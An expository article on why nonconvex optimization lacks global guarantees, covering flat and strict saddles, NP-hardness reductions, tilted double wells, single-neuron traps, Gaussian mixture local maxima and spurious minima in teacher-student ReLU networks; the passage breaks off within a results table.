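# Spurious local minimizers, flat saddles and the NP-hardness of local search: why nonconvex optimization has no general global guarantee

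## Critical points, descent methods and computational hardness

Mathematical optimization is the study of finding the input at which a function, called the objective, takes its smallest value. The objective is written $f$, and its input $x$ is a list of $n$ real numbers. When fitting a model to data, for example, $x$ holds the model's parameters and $f(x)$ measures how badly the model fits. Some objectives are convex, which means roughly that their graph is a single bowl, and fast methods are guaranteed to find the lowest point of many of them. The rest are nonconvex. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the lowest point of every nonconvex objective, and there are good reasons to think that none exists.

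The difficulty is partly geometric and partly computational. A descent method can end in a valley that is not the deepest one, or slow almost to a standstill on nearly level ground that is not a valley. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need, studies the computational part.

### Critical points and their kinds

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of first derivatives of $f$ at $x$. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. The Hessian $\nabla^2 f(x)$ is the symmetric $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives. For a unit vector $d$, the number $d^T \nabla^2 f(x)\, d$ is the curvature of $f$ along $d$, which is positive if the graph bends upward and negative if it bends downward. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue exactly when this curvature is negative for some $d$.

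A critical point, or stationary point, is a point where the gradient is zero. Numerical methods rarely reach one exactly, so they are designed to find an $\epsilon$-approximate critical point, where the length of the gradient is at most a small number $\epsilon$. A point $x$ is a global minimizer if $f(x) \le f(y)$ for every permitted $y$, and a local minimizer if this holds for every permitted $y$ within some positive distance of $x$. A local minimizer that is not global is called spurious.

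One variable is enough to have both kinds. Take

$$f(x) = 3x^4 + 4x^3 - 12x^2, \qquad f'(x) = 12x(x-1)(x+2).$$

The critical points are $-2$, $0$ and $1$, with values $-32$, $0$ and $-5$. So $-2$ is the global minimizer, $1$ is a spurious local minimizer, and $0$ is a local maximizer between them.

With two variables a critical point can also be a saddle, from which the objective rises one way and falls another. The standard example is $x^2 - y^2$ at the origin, where the Hessian is diagonal with entries $2$ and $-2$. A critical point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue is a strict saddle. (By this definition the local maximizer at $0$ in the previous example counts as one too, since all that matters to a descent method is that the second derivatives reveal a way down.)

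Changing the exponent gives $x^2 - y^4$, whose Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $2$ and $0$. The origin is still not a local minimizer, because the objective equals $-t^4$ at $(0,t)$, which is negative for every $t \neq 0$. This is a flat saddle, a critical point that is not a local minimizer although its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The function $x^2 + y^4$ has the same value, gradient and Hessian at the origin, but the origin is its global minimizer. No test that uses only those quantities can therefore tell the saddle from the minimizer.

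A second-order point is a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, note that every local minimizer is a second-order point and every second-order point is a critical point. Neither converse holds. The origin of $x^2 - y^2$ is critical but not second-order, and the origin of $x^2 - y^4$ is a flat saddle, so it is second-order but not a local minimizer.

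### Gradient descent

Gradient descent is the simplest descent method. From the current point $x_k$ it takes a step against the gradient,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta \nabla f(x_k),$$

where the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. For small $\eta$ the new value is approximately $f(x_k) - \eta \|\nabla f(x_k)\|^2$, so the objective goes down whenever the gradient is not zero. At a critical point of any kind the update leaves $x_k$ where it is.

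Each update uses only the slope at the current point. On the quartic above, the slope at $x = 2$ is $96$, so a step with $\eta = 0.01$ moves from there to $1.04$. Later steps converge to $1$, where the value is $-5$. The slope near $1$ gives no information about the lower value of $-32$ at $-2$.

Curvature does enter, but indirectly, through the way the gradient changes from one point to the next. Near a critical point $\bar{x}$ with Hessian $H$, the gradient is approximately $H(x - \bar{x})$. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step therefore multiplies the distance from $\bar{x}$ by about $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is positive and $\eta$ is small, the distance shrinks. If $\lambda$ is negative, it grows. On $x^2 - y^2$ with $\eta = 0.1$, every step multiplies $x$ by $0.8$ and $y$ by $1.2$, so the method drifts off the saddle without ever computing a second derivative,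 provided $y$ was not exactly zero at the start. (How long the drift can take in high dimension is a separate matter.)

At the origin, the Hessian of $x^2 - y^4$ has a zero eigenvalue in the $y$ direction, so gradient descent has no negative curvature to follow and moves away from the saddle only through the much smaller slope of $-y^4$. From $y = 0.01$, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes $y$ by $0.0000004$, compared with $0.002$ on the strict saddle $x^2 - y^2$.

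### Why convexity removes the problem

A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph:

$$f\big((1-t)x + ty\big) \le (1-t)f(x) + t f(y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The function $x^2 + y^2$ is an example. For a differentiable convex function every critical point is a global minimizer, and the proof takes three lines. Subtract $f(x)$ from both sides of the inequality and divide by $t$, which gives

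$$\frac{f(x + t(y-x)) - f(x)}{t} \le f(y) - f(x).$$

As $t$ shrinks to zero, the left side tends to the slope at $x$ in the direction of $y$, which is $\nabla f(x)^T (y - x)$. If $x$ is a critical point, that slope is zero, so $0 \le f(y) - f(x)$ for every $y$.

The convexity inequality turns local information (a zero gradient at one point) into a statement about every other point. A convex function therefore has no spurious local minimizers or saddles. Without the inequality, a zero gradient at $x$ implies nothing about $f$ far from $x$.

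### The two geometric obstructions

*From Symmetry to Geometry* (Zhang, Qu and Wright, 2020) surveys nonconvex problems from imaging and data analysis that simple methods do solve, but it first describes two ways descent methods can fail in general. They can become trapped near a spurious local minimizer or stagnate near a flat saddle. On flat saddles, Zhang, Qu and Wright explain that an objective can be so flat around a point that no efficient procedure finds a direction of descent, and that finding even a local minimizer is NP-hard in general (the next part explains this term).

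Strict saddles are not on this list because known methods can escape them. If every critical point that is not a local minimizer has a direction of negative curvature, these methods converge efficiently to a local minimizer, some by computing the Hessian and others using only gradients. Results this general do not establish whether that minimizer is global. The classical theory of efficient nonconvex methods therefore guaranteed only convergence to some critical point, or to some local minimizer if the function is not too flat.

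These are worst-case obstructions. Zhang and colleagues stress that gradient descent often works surprisingly well in practice, and their survey is largely an attempt to explain why for one family of problems.

Sampling the whole space instead of using descent would avoid both traps, but it can take an enormous number of samples. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020) present the standard argument in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*. Let the objective be defined on the unit cube in $n$ dimensions, with slope at most $M$. Divide the cube into cells of side $2\epsilon/M$, and make the objective zero except in one cell, where it dips to $-\epsilon$ at the center. A method that learns only values and derivatives at the points it samples gets zero every time until it reaches that cell, so in the worst case it has to try essentially all $(M/2\epsilon)^n$ cells. With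 $M = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and ten variables, that is $10^{20}$ cells.

This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to methods that query the objective point by point. An algorithm given the formula for $f$ might exploit its structure, and proving limits on such algorithms requires complexity theory.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions and measures an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of that length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers.

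NP is the class of questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check it. But for the general problem, with any network and any group size, nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups.

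The class coNP is defined like NP, but with a short, quick-to-check proof for every "no" instead of every "yes". For example, "Does this network contain no group of 300 mutual friends?" is in coNP, because a single such group proves that the answer is "no". There is no obvious short proof that such a group is absent, and nobody has proved or disproved that NP and coNP are the same class.

A reduction from problem A to problem B converts any instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

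Danilova and colleagues reproduce a reduction that shows how a combinatorial puzzle can hide inside a smooth function. The puzzle is to decide whether whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ can go into two piles with equal totals, which is an NP-complete problem. In other words, is there a choice of signs that makes $a_1 \pm a_2 \pm \dots \pm a_n$ equal to zero? From the numbers, build the objective

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i^4 - \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)^4 + (1 - x_1)^4.$$

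The first two terms together are never negative, and they cancel only when all the $x_i^2$ are equal. The last term is zero only when $x_1 = 1$. So if $f(x) = 0$, every $x_i$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the signed sum must be zero for the remaining term to be zero. For the numbers $3, 1, 2$, the global minimum is zero, reached at $(1, -1, -1)$ because $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$. For $3, 1, 1$, the signed sums are $5$, $3$, $3$ and $1$, so the global minimum is above zero. An algorithm that computed the global minimum of every such polynomial in polynomial time would also solve the puzzle, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

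An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but NP-hardness does not imply that the problem takes exponential time. Many researchers used to assume the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be satisfied. An OpenAI proof refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that is faster than $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c > 0$ but still far slower than polynomial, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved its algebraic analogue, that VP differs from VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require.

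### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Hardness results in nonconvex optimization concern at least four tasks: finding a global minimizer, finding a local minimizer, deciding whether a local minimizer exists, and deciding whether a given point is a local minimizer. A theorem about one task does not automatically apply to the others.

Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic*, have a tiny example that pulls them apart. Minimize

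$$q(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } x_1 \ge 0,\ x_2 \ge 0.$$

The origin is not a local minimizer, because $q(0,t) = -2t^2$ is negative for every $t > 0$. The point $(1,0)$ is a local minimizer, because $q$ is $0$ there and $q = 2x_2(x_1 - x_2)$ is at least $0$ at nearby permitted points. There is no global minimizer, since $-2t^2$ decreases without bound as $t$ grows.

Adding the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ makes the permitted region closed and bounded. A continuous function on such a region always attains its minimum, which here is $-2$ at $(0,1)$. The point $(1,0)$ is a spurious local minimizer. The global minimizer is easy to find in this example, but in many dimensions, knowing that one exists does not help locate it.

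It is NP-hard to recognise whether a given point is a local minimizer of a quadratic function under linear constraints. When Pardalos and Vavasis listed open problems in 1992, they pointed out that this did not rule out an efficient method for finding some other local minimizer that is easy to verify. The question stayed open for almost three decades, until Ahmadi and Zhang proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimizer of such a function in general, even on a bounded region.

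They also observe that the problem of deciding whether a local minimizer exists, for quartic polynomials or for quadratic functions on an unbounded region, is probably not in NP, because membership would imply NP = coNP. The natural proof that a local minimizer exists is to exhibit one, but this places the problem in NP only if the proof can be checked in polynomial time.

Critical points, by contrast, are easy to recognise but can be hard to find. Checking a given point only requires evaluating the gradient to see whether it is zero, but Ahmadi and Zhang show that deciding whether a cubic polynomial has a critical point is NP-hard. Finding a local minimizer of a cubic polynomial, however, reduces to solving a series of semidefinite programs, a well-understood class of convex problems, even though every local minimizer is a critical point.

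## How spurious local minimizers trap descent methods

### A tilted double well

The smallest useful example has two valleys, one a little deeper than the other:

$$f(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3x, \qquad f'(x) = 4x^3 - 4x + 0.3.$$

Without the last term the valleys would have equal depth, with their lowest points at $-1$ and $1$. The term $0.3x$ tilts the graph and lowers the left side. The derivative has three roots:

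| $x$ | $f(x)$ | $f''(x)$ | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.036$ | $-0.305$ | $8.87$ | global minimizer |
| $0.075$ | $1.011$ | $-3.93$ | hilltop (local maximizer) |
| $0.960$ | $0.294$ | $7.06$ | spurious local minimizer |

The slope is negative between the hilltop at $0.0754$ and the spurious minimizer at $0.960$, so gradient descent moves right there, and it moves left beyond $0.960$, where the slope is positive. Every start above $0.0754$ therefore leads to the spurious minimizer, and every start below it leads to the global one.

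This assumes small steps. With step size $\eta = 0.01$, the update $x - \eta f'(x)$ is an increasing function of $x$ on $[-2, 2]$ and does not move the hilltop, so no step can cross it. Larger steps can cross it, but not necessarily toward the global minimizer. With $\eta = 0.1$, descent from $2$ jumps to $-0.43$ and ends at the global minimizer, while descent from $-2$ jumps to $0.37$ and ends at the spurious one.

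### Fifty copies

In one dimension the trap is a nuisance at most. A uniformly random start on $[-2, 2]$ falls on the good side with probability $2.0754/4 \approx 0.519$, so two or three tries usually suffice. Now add up 50 independent copies:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_{50}) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} f(x_i).$$

A point is a local minimizer of $F$ exactly when each coordinate is at one of the two minimizers of $f$, so $F$ has $2^{50}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, local minimizers. Only one of them, with every coordinate at $-1.036$, is global. The value of $F$ there is about $-15.3$, and each coordinate at the other minimizer of $f$ adds $0.6$.

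Gradient descent on $F$ treats each coordinate separately, because the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ depends only on $x_i$. A uniform start on $[-2,2]^{50}$ reaches the global minimizer only if all 50 coordinates start on the good side, which has probability

$$0.51886^{50} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{-15},$$

or about 6 in $10^{15}$. A typical run leaves about 24 coordinates in the wrong valley and ends near $-0.8$.

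### Restarts, noise and exhaustive search

The usual remedy is to restart from many random points and keep the best result. If descent reaches the global minimizer from a fraction $\mu$ of the starting region, finding it takes about $1/\mu$ random starts. Danilova and colleagues point out that when the good starts form a ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, $\mu$ shrinks like $r^n$, so the number of restarts should grow exponentially with $n$. The 50-fold copy needs about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ starts. At a million runs per second, that would take between five and six years, and with 100 coordinates instead of 50 it would take about $10^{15}$ years. Even the best of a million runs typically has about eight coordinates in the wrong valley.

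Another remedy is to add random noise to every step, so that the method sometimes climbs. The standard version, Langevin dynamics, is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta \nabla f(x_k) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\, \xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $T$ is a parameter called the temperature. With small steps, the long-run probability of finding the method near $x$ is proportional to $e^{-f(x)/T}$, which favors low values, and more strongly so at low temperature. The price is time. To leave a valley the noise has to carry the method over a barrier of some height $H$, and the typical wait grows like $e^{H/T}$.

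On the 50-fold copy, adding noise works far better than restarting. The barrier out of the spurious valley is $1.011 - 0.294 = 0.717$. At $T = 1/8$ and $\eta = 0.01$, standard approximations give a wait of roughly 40,000 steps to cross it. In the long run, each coordinate spends about 99% of its time in the deeper valley, and all 50 are there at once about 60% of the time. So a few hundred thousand noisy steps, followed by plain gradient descent to reach the bottom, have a good chance of finding the global minimizer.

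The second phase matters because noise at temperature $T$ keeps the value of $F$ about $50 \times T/2$ above the minimum on average, which is about $3$ at $T = 1/8$. Getting this below $0.6$, the gap to the next-best minimizer, by cooling alone would take $T \approx 0.024$, and $e^{0.717/0.024}$ is about $10^{13}$. Herman, Ozgul and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions*, prove corresponding results for sums of low-dimensional functions in $d$ variables. Noise alone must run at a temperature of order $1/d$ to reach a fixed accuracy, which takes time exponential in $d$. Noise at a temperature of order $1/\log d$ followed by gradient descent takes only polynomial time, but the exponent depends on the function and can be arbitrarily large.

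For the tilted double well, the exponent is roughly the barrier divided by the difference in depth, $0.717/0.6 \approx 1.2$. If the tilt is $0.03$ instead of $0.3$, the barrier rises to about $0.97$, the difference in depth falls to $0.06$, and the exponent becomes about $16$. Since $50^{16}$ is about $10^{27}$, restarts would be faster at 50 coordinates, although they would also be far too slow to be practical.

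Exhaustive search avoids traps, but it needs exponentially many evaluations, as already described for a grid of cells, and Zhang and colleagues note that searching at random points has the same problem. Testing one point in each combination of valleys would take $2^{50}$ evaluations here. Spreading the points better helps little, because the largest gap left by $m$ well-spread points in $n$ dimensions shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/n}$, so halving it takes about $2^n$ times as many points. Danilova and colleagues also describe a method that uses a known bound on the slope to decide where to look next, since a high value at one point rules out very low values nearby. It works well in one dimension but tends to slow down as the dimension grows.

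### Many minimizers do not make a problem hard

None of these methods uses the fact that $F$ is a sum of 50 separate functions. An algorithm that minimizes over one coordinate at a time solves the problem with 50 one-dimensional searches, despite the $2^{50}$ local minimizers.

Leng, Zheng and Wu (2023), in *A Quantum-Classical Performance Separation in Nonconvex Optimization*, tried to remove this shortcut. They summed $d$ copies of a very similar tilted double well and applied a random rotation, which keeps every valley but mixes the coordinates. They then ran six standard solvers on thousands of these functions and measured the time each needed for a 99% chance of success. For simulated annealing, basin-hopping (repeated local descent with random jumps) and two Newton-type methods, the time grew exponentially with $d$ in tests of up to 10 or 15 dimensions.

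That is evidence about those solvers with those settings. Herman and colleagues argue that basin-hopping with suitable parameters solves these same functions efficiently, and they also give a direct way to undo the rotation. If $F_U(x) = \sum_k w\big((Ux)_k\big)$ with $U$ a rotation matrix, then

$$\nabla^2 F_U(x) = U^T D(x)\, U,$$

where $D(x)$ is diagonal with entries $w''\big((Ux)_k\big)$. The eigenvectors of the Hessian at a single random point are the hidden axes (as long as the diagonal entries differ). After that, $d$ one-dimensional searches finish the job. Leng and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that a specially designed algorithm might exploit the hidden structure.

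So counting local minimizers does not measure difficulty.

### Global minimization is NP-hard

The quartic polynomial that encodes the two-pile puzzle gives a limit on every algorithm, including those that read the formula. With its terms grouped differently, it is

$$f(x) = \sum_i (x_i^2 - m)^2 + \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)^4 + (1 - x_1)^4, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2.$$

Without the last term, $x = 0$ would give the value $0$ for any numbers. Adding the term ensures that the minimum is $0$ exactly when the numbers sum to $0$ under some choice of signs.

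When every coordinate is $1$ or $-1$ and $x_1 = 1$, only the middle term can be nonzero. For the numbers $(3,1,2)$ and $(3,1,1)$ it gives these values:

| Signs | $(3,1,2)$ | $(3,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | $6^4 = 1296$ | $5^4 = 625$ |
| $(1,1,-1)$ | $2^4 = 16$ | $3^4 = 81$ |
| $(1,-1,1)$ | $4^4 = 256$ | $3^4 = 81$ |
| $(1,-1,-1)$ | $0$ | $1^4 = 1$ |

For $(3,1,2)$ the last row gives the global minimum. For $(3,1,1)$ the global minimum is lower than the value $1$ in the last row, because $x$ may take values other than $1$ and $-1$. The minimum is about $0.059$ and occurs near $(0.61, -0.74, -0.74)$. Of this, $0.021$ comes from the unequal squares, $0.015$ from the signed total of $0.35$, and $0.023$ from the last term.

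When the numbers $a_i$ are large, the minimum can be positive but tiny. No choice of signs makes $1001$, $500$ and $500$ sum to zero, yet $f(1, -1.001, -1.001)$ is below $0.000003$. A solver that stopped at five decimal places could not tell this value from zero. The reduction still works, because if $f(x)$ is smaller than a fixed constant divided by the fourth power of $\sum_i a_i$, rounding each coordinate to $1$ or $-1$ gives signs that make the sum exactly zero. Even approximating the global minimum is therefore NP-hard if the required number of digits may grow with the length of the input.

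If the $a_i$ are small, the puzzle can be solved quickly with a table of all reachable totals, but no known method is fast on every instance when they have many digits. Trying all signs takes $2^{n-1}$ attempts, which is again $2^{50}$ for $n = 51$.

For methods that use random restarts or noise, the hardness result assumes that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithms, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. The proof does not show where the traps are, and an individual quartic may be easy to minimize.

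### One neuron, exponentially many minimizers

Traps also appear when people fit quite simple models to data. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, studied an artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. With the logistic curve $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and squared error, fitting the weights $w$ to examples $(x_t, y_t)$ means minimizing

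$$E(w) = \sum_t \big(y_t - \sigma(x_t \cdot w)\big)^2.$$

Two examples are enough to create a trap for a neuron with a single input. Suppose they are $(10,\ 0.55)$ and $(0.7,\ 0.25)$, where the first number is the input and the second is the desired output. The best weight is about $0.013$, with error $0.064$. Another local minimizer lies near $-1.57$, with error $0.30$, and the hilltop between them is near $-0.53$. At $w = -1.57$ the neuron fits the example $(0.7,\ 0.25)$ almost perfectly. Its output for the example $(10,\ 0.55)$ is $\sigma(-15.7)$, which is almost zero and hardly changes when $w$ changes slightly, so that example contributes a large error but almost no slope.

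This flattening, known as saturation, lets Auer and colleagues add minimizers one at a time. Suppose some examples already produce several local minimizers at positive weights. Add one more example with a very large input. Its error has a dip very close to $w = 0$, where the error from the old examples is nearly constant, so the dip creates a new minimizer. Near the old minimizers, the new example is saturated and adds a nearly constant amount to the error, so they all survive. Repeating this step gives $n$ examples with $n$ local minimizers.

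With $d$ weights, the numbers of local minimizers multiply as they do in the 50-fold double well. If the $n$ examples are divided into $d$ equal groups, each with nonzero input for only its own weight, the error becomes a sum of $d$ one-variable functions with $n/d$ dips each, so it has at least $\lfloor n/d \rfloor^d$ local minimizers. Ten examples with two weights give 25. A hundred examples with 20 weights give $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion, and the construction can make the vast majority of them worse than the best one.

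The examples in this construction are contrived, and Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce exponentially many minimizers. They also found two conditions that remove the traps:

- If some weight vector fits every example exactly, there are no spurious local minimizers. Along a straight line away from that vector, each output moves steadily away from its target (or stays put), so the error never decreases.
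- If the loss matches the curve, the error is convex for any data. For the logistic curve the matching loss is the entropic loss, now usually called cross-entropy. The Hessian of each example's loss is then $\sigma'(x_t \cdot w)\, x_t x_t^T$, which has no negative eigenvalue.

The second condition means that the traps come from combining the logistic curve with squared error, and a different loss avoids them. In networks with several neurons, changing the loss is not enough to avoid them. The first condition does not remove saturation, so gradient descent with squared error can still be very slow where the error is almost flat.

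### Mixtures of Gaussians

A Gaussian mixture model describes data that come from several clusters. Here the $M$ clusters are equally likely, each is a Gaussian with variance $1$ in every direction, and only their centers are unknown. The standard way to estimate the centers is to maximize the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the data. This is the same as minimizing the negative log-likelihood, so a bad local maximum of the likelihood is a spurious local minimizer of the negative log-likelihood.

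The usual algorithm is expectation-maximization, or EM. Each round, it computes the probability that each data point belongs to each current center. It then moves each center to the average of the data, weighted by the probabilities for that center. A variant called first-order EM moves each center only a small step toward that average, which amounts to gradient ascent on the likelihood.

Nathan Srebro had conjectured that with unlimited data from such a mixture, the likelihood has no bad local maxima. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) disproved this in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, using three clusters on a line. The true centers are $-R$, $R$ and $\gamma R$, with $\gamma$ very large, so the third cluster is far from the other two. If the estimated centers are at $0$, $\gamma R$ and $\gamma R$, the first covers the two nearby clusters and the other two share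 the distant one.

To fix this, one of the two shared centers would have to travel to the other clusters. Jin and colleagues consider a region around this configuration where one center is below $\gamma R/3$ and the other two are above $2\gamma R/3$. When $\gamma$ is large, the log-likelihood at $(0, \gamma R, \gamma R)$ is about $\tfrac{1}{3}\log 2 \approx 0.23$ higher than anywhere on the region's boundary. This is because two centers in the far cluster double the modeled density for the third of the data that comes from it, and the doubling is lost when one of them leaves. The region must therefore contain a local maximum, and the true centers lie outside the region.

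That local maximum is a poor fit. The center at $0$ is a distance $R$ from both clusters it covers, which lowers the average log-likelihood by about $R^2/3$ compared with the true centers when the clusters are well separated. This gap grows without limit as $R$ grows.

A trap that random starts rarely reach would not matter much in practice, so Jin and colleagues also studied how often EM ends badly. They start it in a common way, by choosing $M$ data points at random as the initial centers. For their hard example they place the true centers in two distant groups, split each group into two smaller groups, and so on down to single centers. They prove that if both halves of a group contain initial centers, no center ever crosses from one half to the other. EM can then succeed only if each half starts with exactly the right number of centers, or if all the centers start in the same half. The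 same must hold within each half. Let $P_M$ be the probability of a start that could succeed. Apart from a negligible correction,

$$P_M \le \frac{1}{2^{M-1}} + \frac{1}{2} P_{M/2}^2, \qquad P_1 = 1.$$

This gives a success probability of at most $0.63$ for 4 clusters, $0.20$ for 8, $0.021$ for 16, $0.0002$ for 32 and about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for 64. With 64 clusters, EM would need more than 40 million restarts on average. With $M$ clusters, the probability of failure is at least $1 - e^{-cM}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, so the number of restarts grows exponentially with $M$.

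For 64 clusters, the largest scale in the proof's example is more than $10^{15}$ times the width of a cluster, which no real data set resembles. But large separation normally makes clusters easier to tell apart, so the result shows that random starts can fail even when clusters are well separated.

Jin and colleagues also prove that first-order EM, started at random with a small enough constant step, always converges to a critical point and has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. Bad local maxima are therefore the likely cause of its failures, although the theorem does not exclude flat saddles.

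One recommended remedy is to choose the starting centers carefully, for example with a separate estimate based on the averages and correlations in the data. A newer remedy is to fit more centers than there are clusters. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) proves that for $m$ well-separated clusters, on the order of $m \log m$ centers are enough for first-order EM to recover the true mixture from a random start in polynomial time. It takes about the same number of random draws to hit each of $m$ equally likely clusters at least once. However, the extra centers change the shape of the objective near the solution, so standard gradient methods converge more slowly in the final phase, even after they have found the right clusters (*Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, 2026).

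## Spurious local minimizers in neural networks

The spurious local minimizers that Auer and colleagues described for a single neuron disappear when some weight vector fits every example exactly. In networks with several neurons, however, gradient descent can end at a spurious local minimizer even when a perfect fit exists and the data are unlimited and completely regular.

### One network imitating another

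Much of the evidence comes from the teacher-student setting, in which gradient descent trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, whose weights are fixed. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, copying the teacher's weights gives zero error, so every local minimizer with positive error is spurious. In an ordinary fitting problem, the lowest possible error is usually unknown, so it is much harder to tell whether a local minimizer is spurious.

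The networks here have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, where $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A neuron with weight vector $w$ outputs $\mathrm{relu}(w \cdot x)$. This is zero on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and rises linearly on the other side. The network's output is the sum over its neurons. With student vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and teacher vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the loss is

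$$F(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i} \mathrm{relu}(w_i \cdot x) - \sum_{j} \mathrm{relu}(v_j \cdot x)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Averaging over the whole distribution amounts to having unlimited data, so an unlucky sample cannot be the cause of a trap.

The average has an exact formula. For two vectors at angle $\theta$,

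$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{relu}(w \cdot x)\,\mathrm{relu}(v \cdot x)\big] = \frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Expanding the square therefore turns $F$ into an explicit function of the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them.

### A trap certified by computer

Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that this loss has spurious local minimizers, although several researchers had hoped to prove that it has none. Their teacher network had $k$ orthonormal weight vectors, and their student network had $k$ neurons. They ran gradient descent from random starts and examined the runs that stopped with a loss well above zero.

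With six neurons, 3 of 1,000 runs stopped at essentially the same point. In coordinates where the teacher's vectors are the axes, five student neurons nearly match axes 2 to 6. Each has a component of $0.987$ on its own axis, $-0.050$ on the other four of those axes, and $0.308$ on axis 1. The remaining neuron should match axis 1 but points away from it, with $-0.60$ there and $0.22$ on each of the other axes. The positive components of the other five neurons on axis 1 compensate for this.

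The loss at this point is about $0.025$, so the mean squared error is twice that, or $0.050$. The variance of the teacher's output is about $2.05$, so the student accounts for about 97.5% of it. With 20 neurons, the average loss at the spurious local minimizers is $0.033$, and the student accounts for about 99% of the variance. The student therefore approximates the teacher well even at these spurious minimizers.

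A run that stops with a tiny gradient does not prove that a minimizer is nearby. Safran and Shamir closed this gap with three bounds at the stopping point $w$. The gradient has length at most $\epsilon$, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\lambda > 0$, and the third derivatives near $w$ are at most $B$ in every direction. For any unit direction $u$ and small distance $t$, Taylor's theorem then gives

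$$F(w + tu) \ge F(w) - \epsilon t + \frac{\lambda}{2}t^2 - \frac{B}{6}t^3.$$

When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the quadratic term outweighs the other two at a distance slightly greater than $2\epsilon/\lambda$. So $F$ is higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius than at its center. The ball therefore contains a local minimizer, by the same boundary argument Jin and colleagues used for Gaussian mixtures. For the six-neuron student, $\lambda$ is about $0.0047$ and the radius is about $10^{-7}$. The loss cannot fall from $0.025$ to zero over such a short distance, so the minimizer is spurious.

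Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with software that guarantees its digits are correct. Their theorem covers student and teacher networks of equal width from 6 to 20 neurons, and several cases in which the student has one more neuron than the teacher. For networks with fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimizer, which suggests but does not prove that they have no spurious local minimizers.

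The result also holds when the teacher vectors are only nearly orthogonal. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal and almost equal in length, so a random teacher gives nearly the same objective as an orthogonal one, up to rotation and scale. The certificate leaves a gap between the objective's values at the center and on the sphere, and a small enough change to the objective does not close it. For Gaussian teacher vectors in $d$ dimensions, the spurious local minimizers therefore exist with probability at least $1 - e^{-cd}$ for some $c > 0$.

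### How often descent ends at a trap

As with the Gaussian mixtures, the existence of spurious local minimizers does not determine how often random starts end at one. Safran and Shamir measured this frequency with 1,000 runs for each pair of widths. The table gives the percentage that ended at a verified spurious local minimizer.

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
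|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tried |

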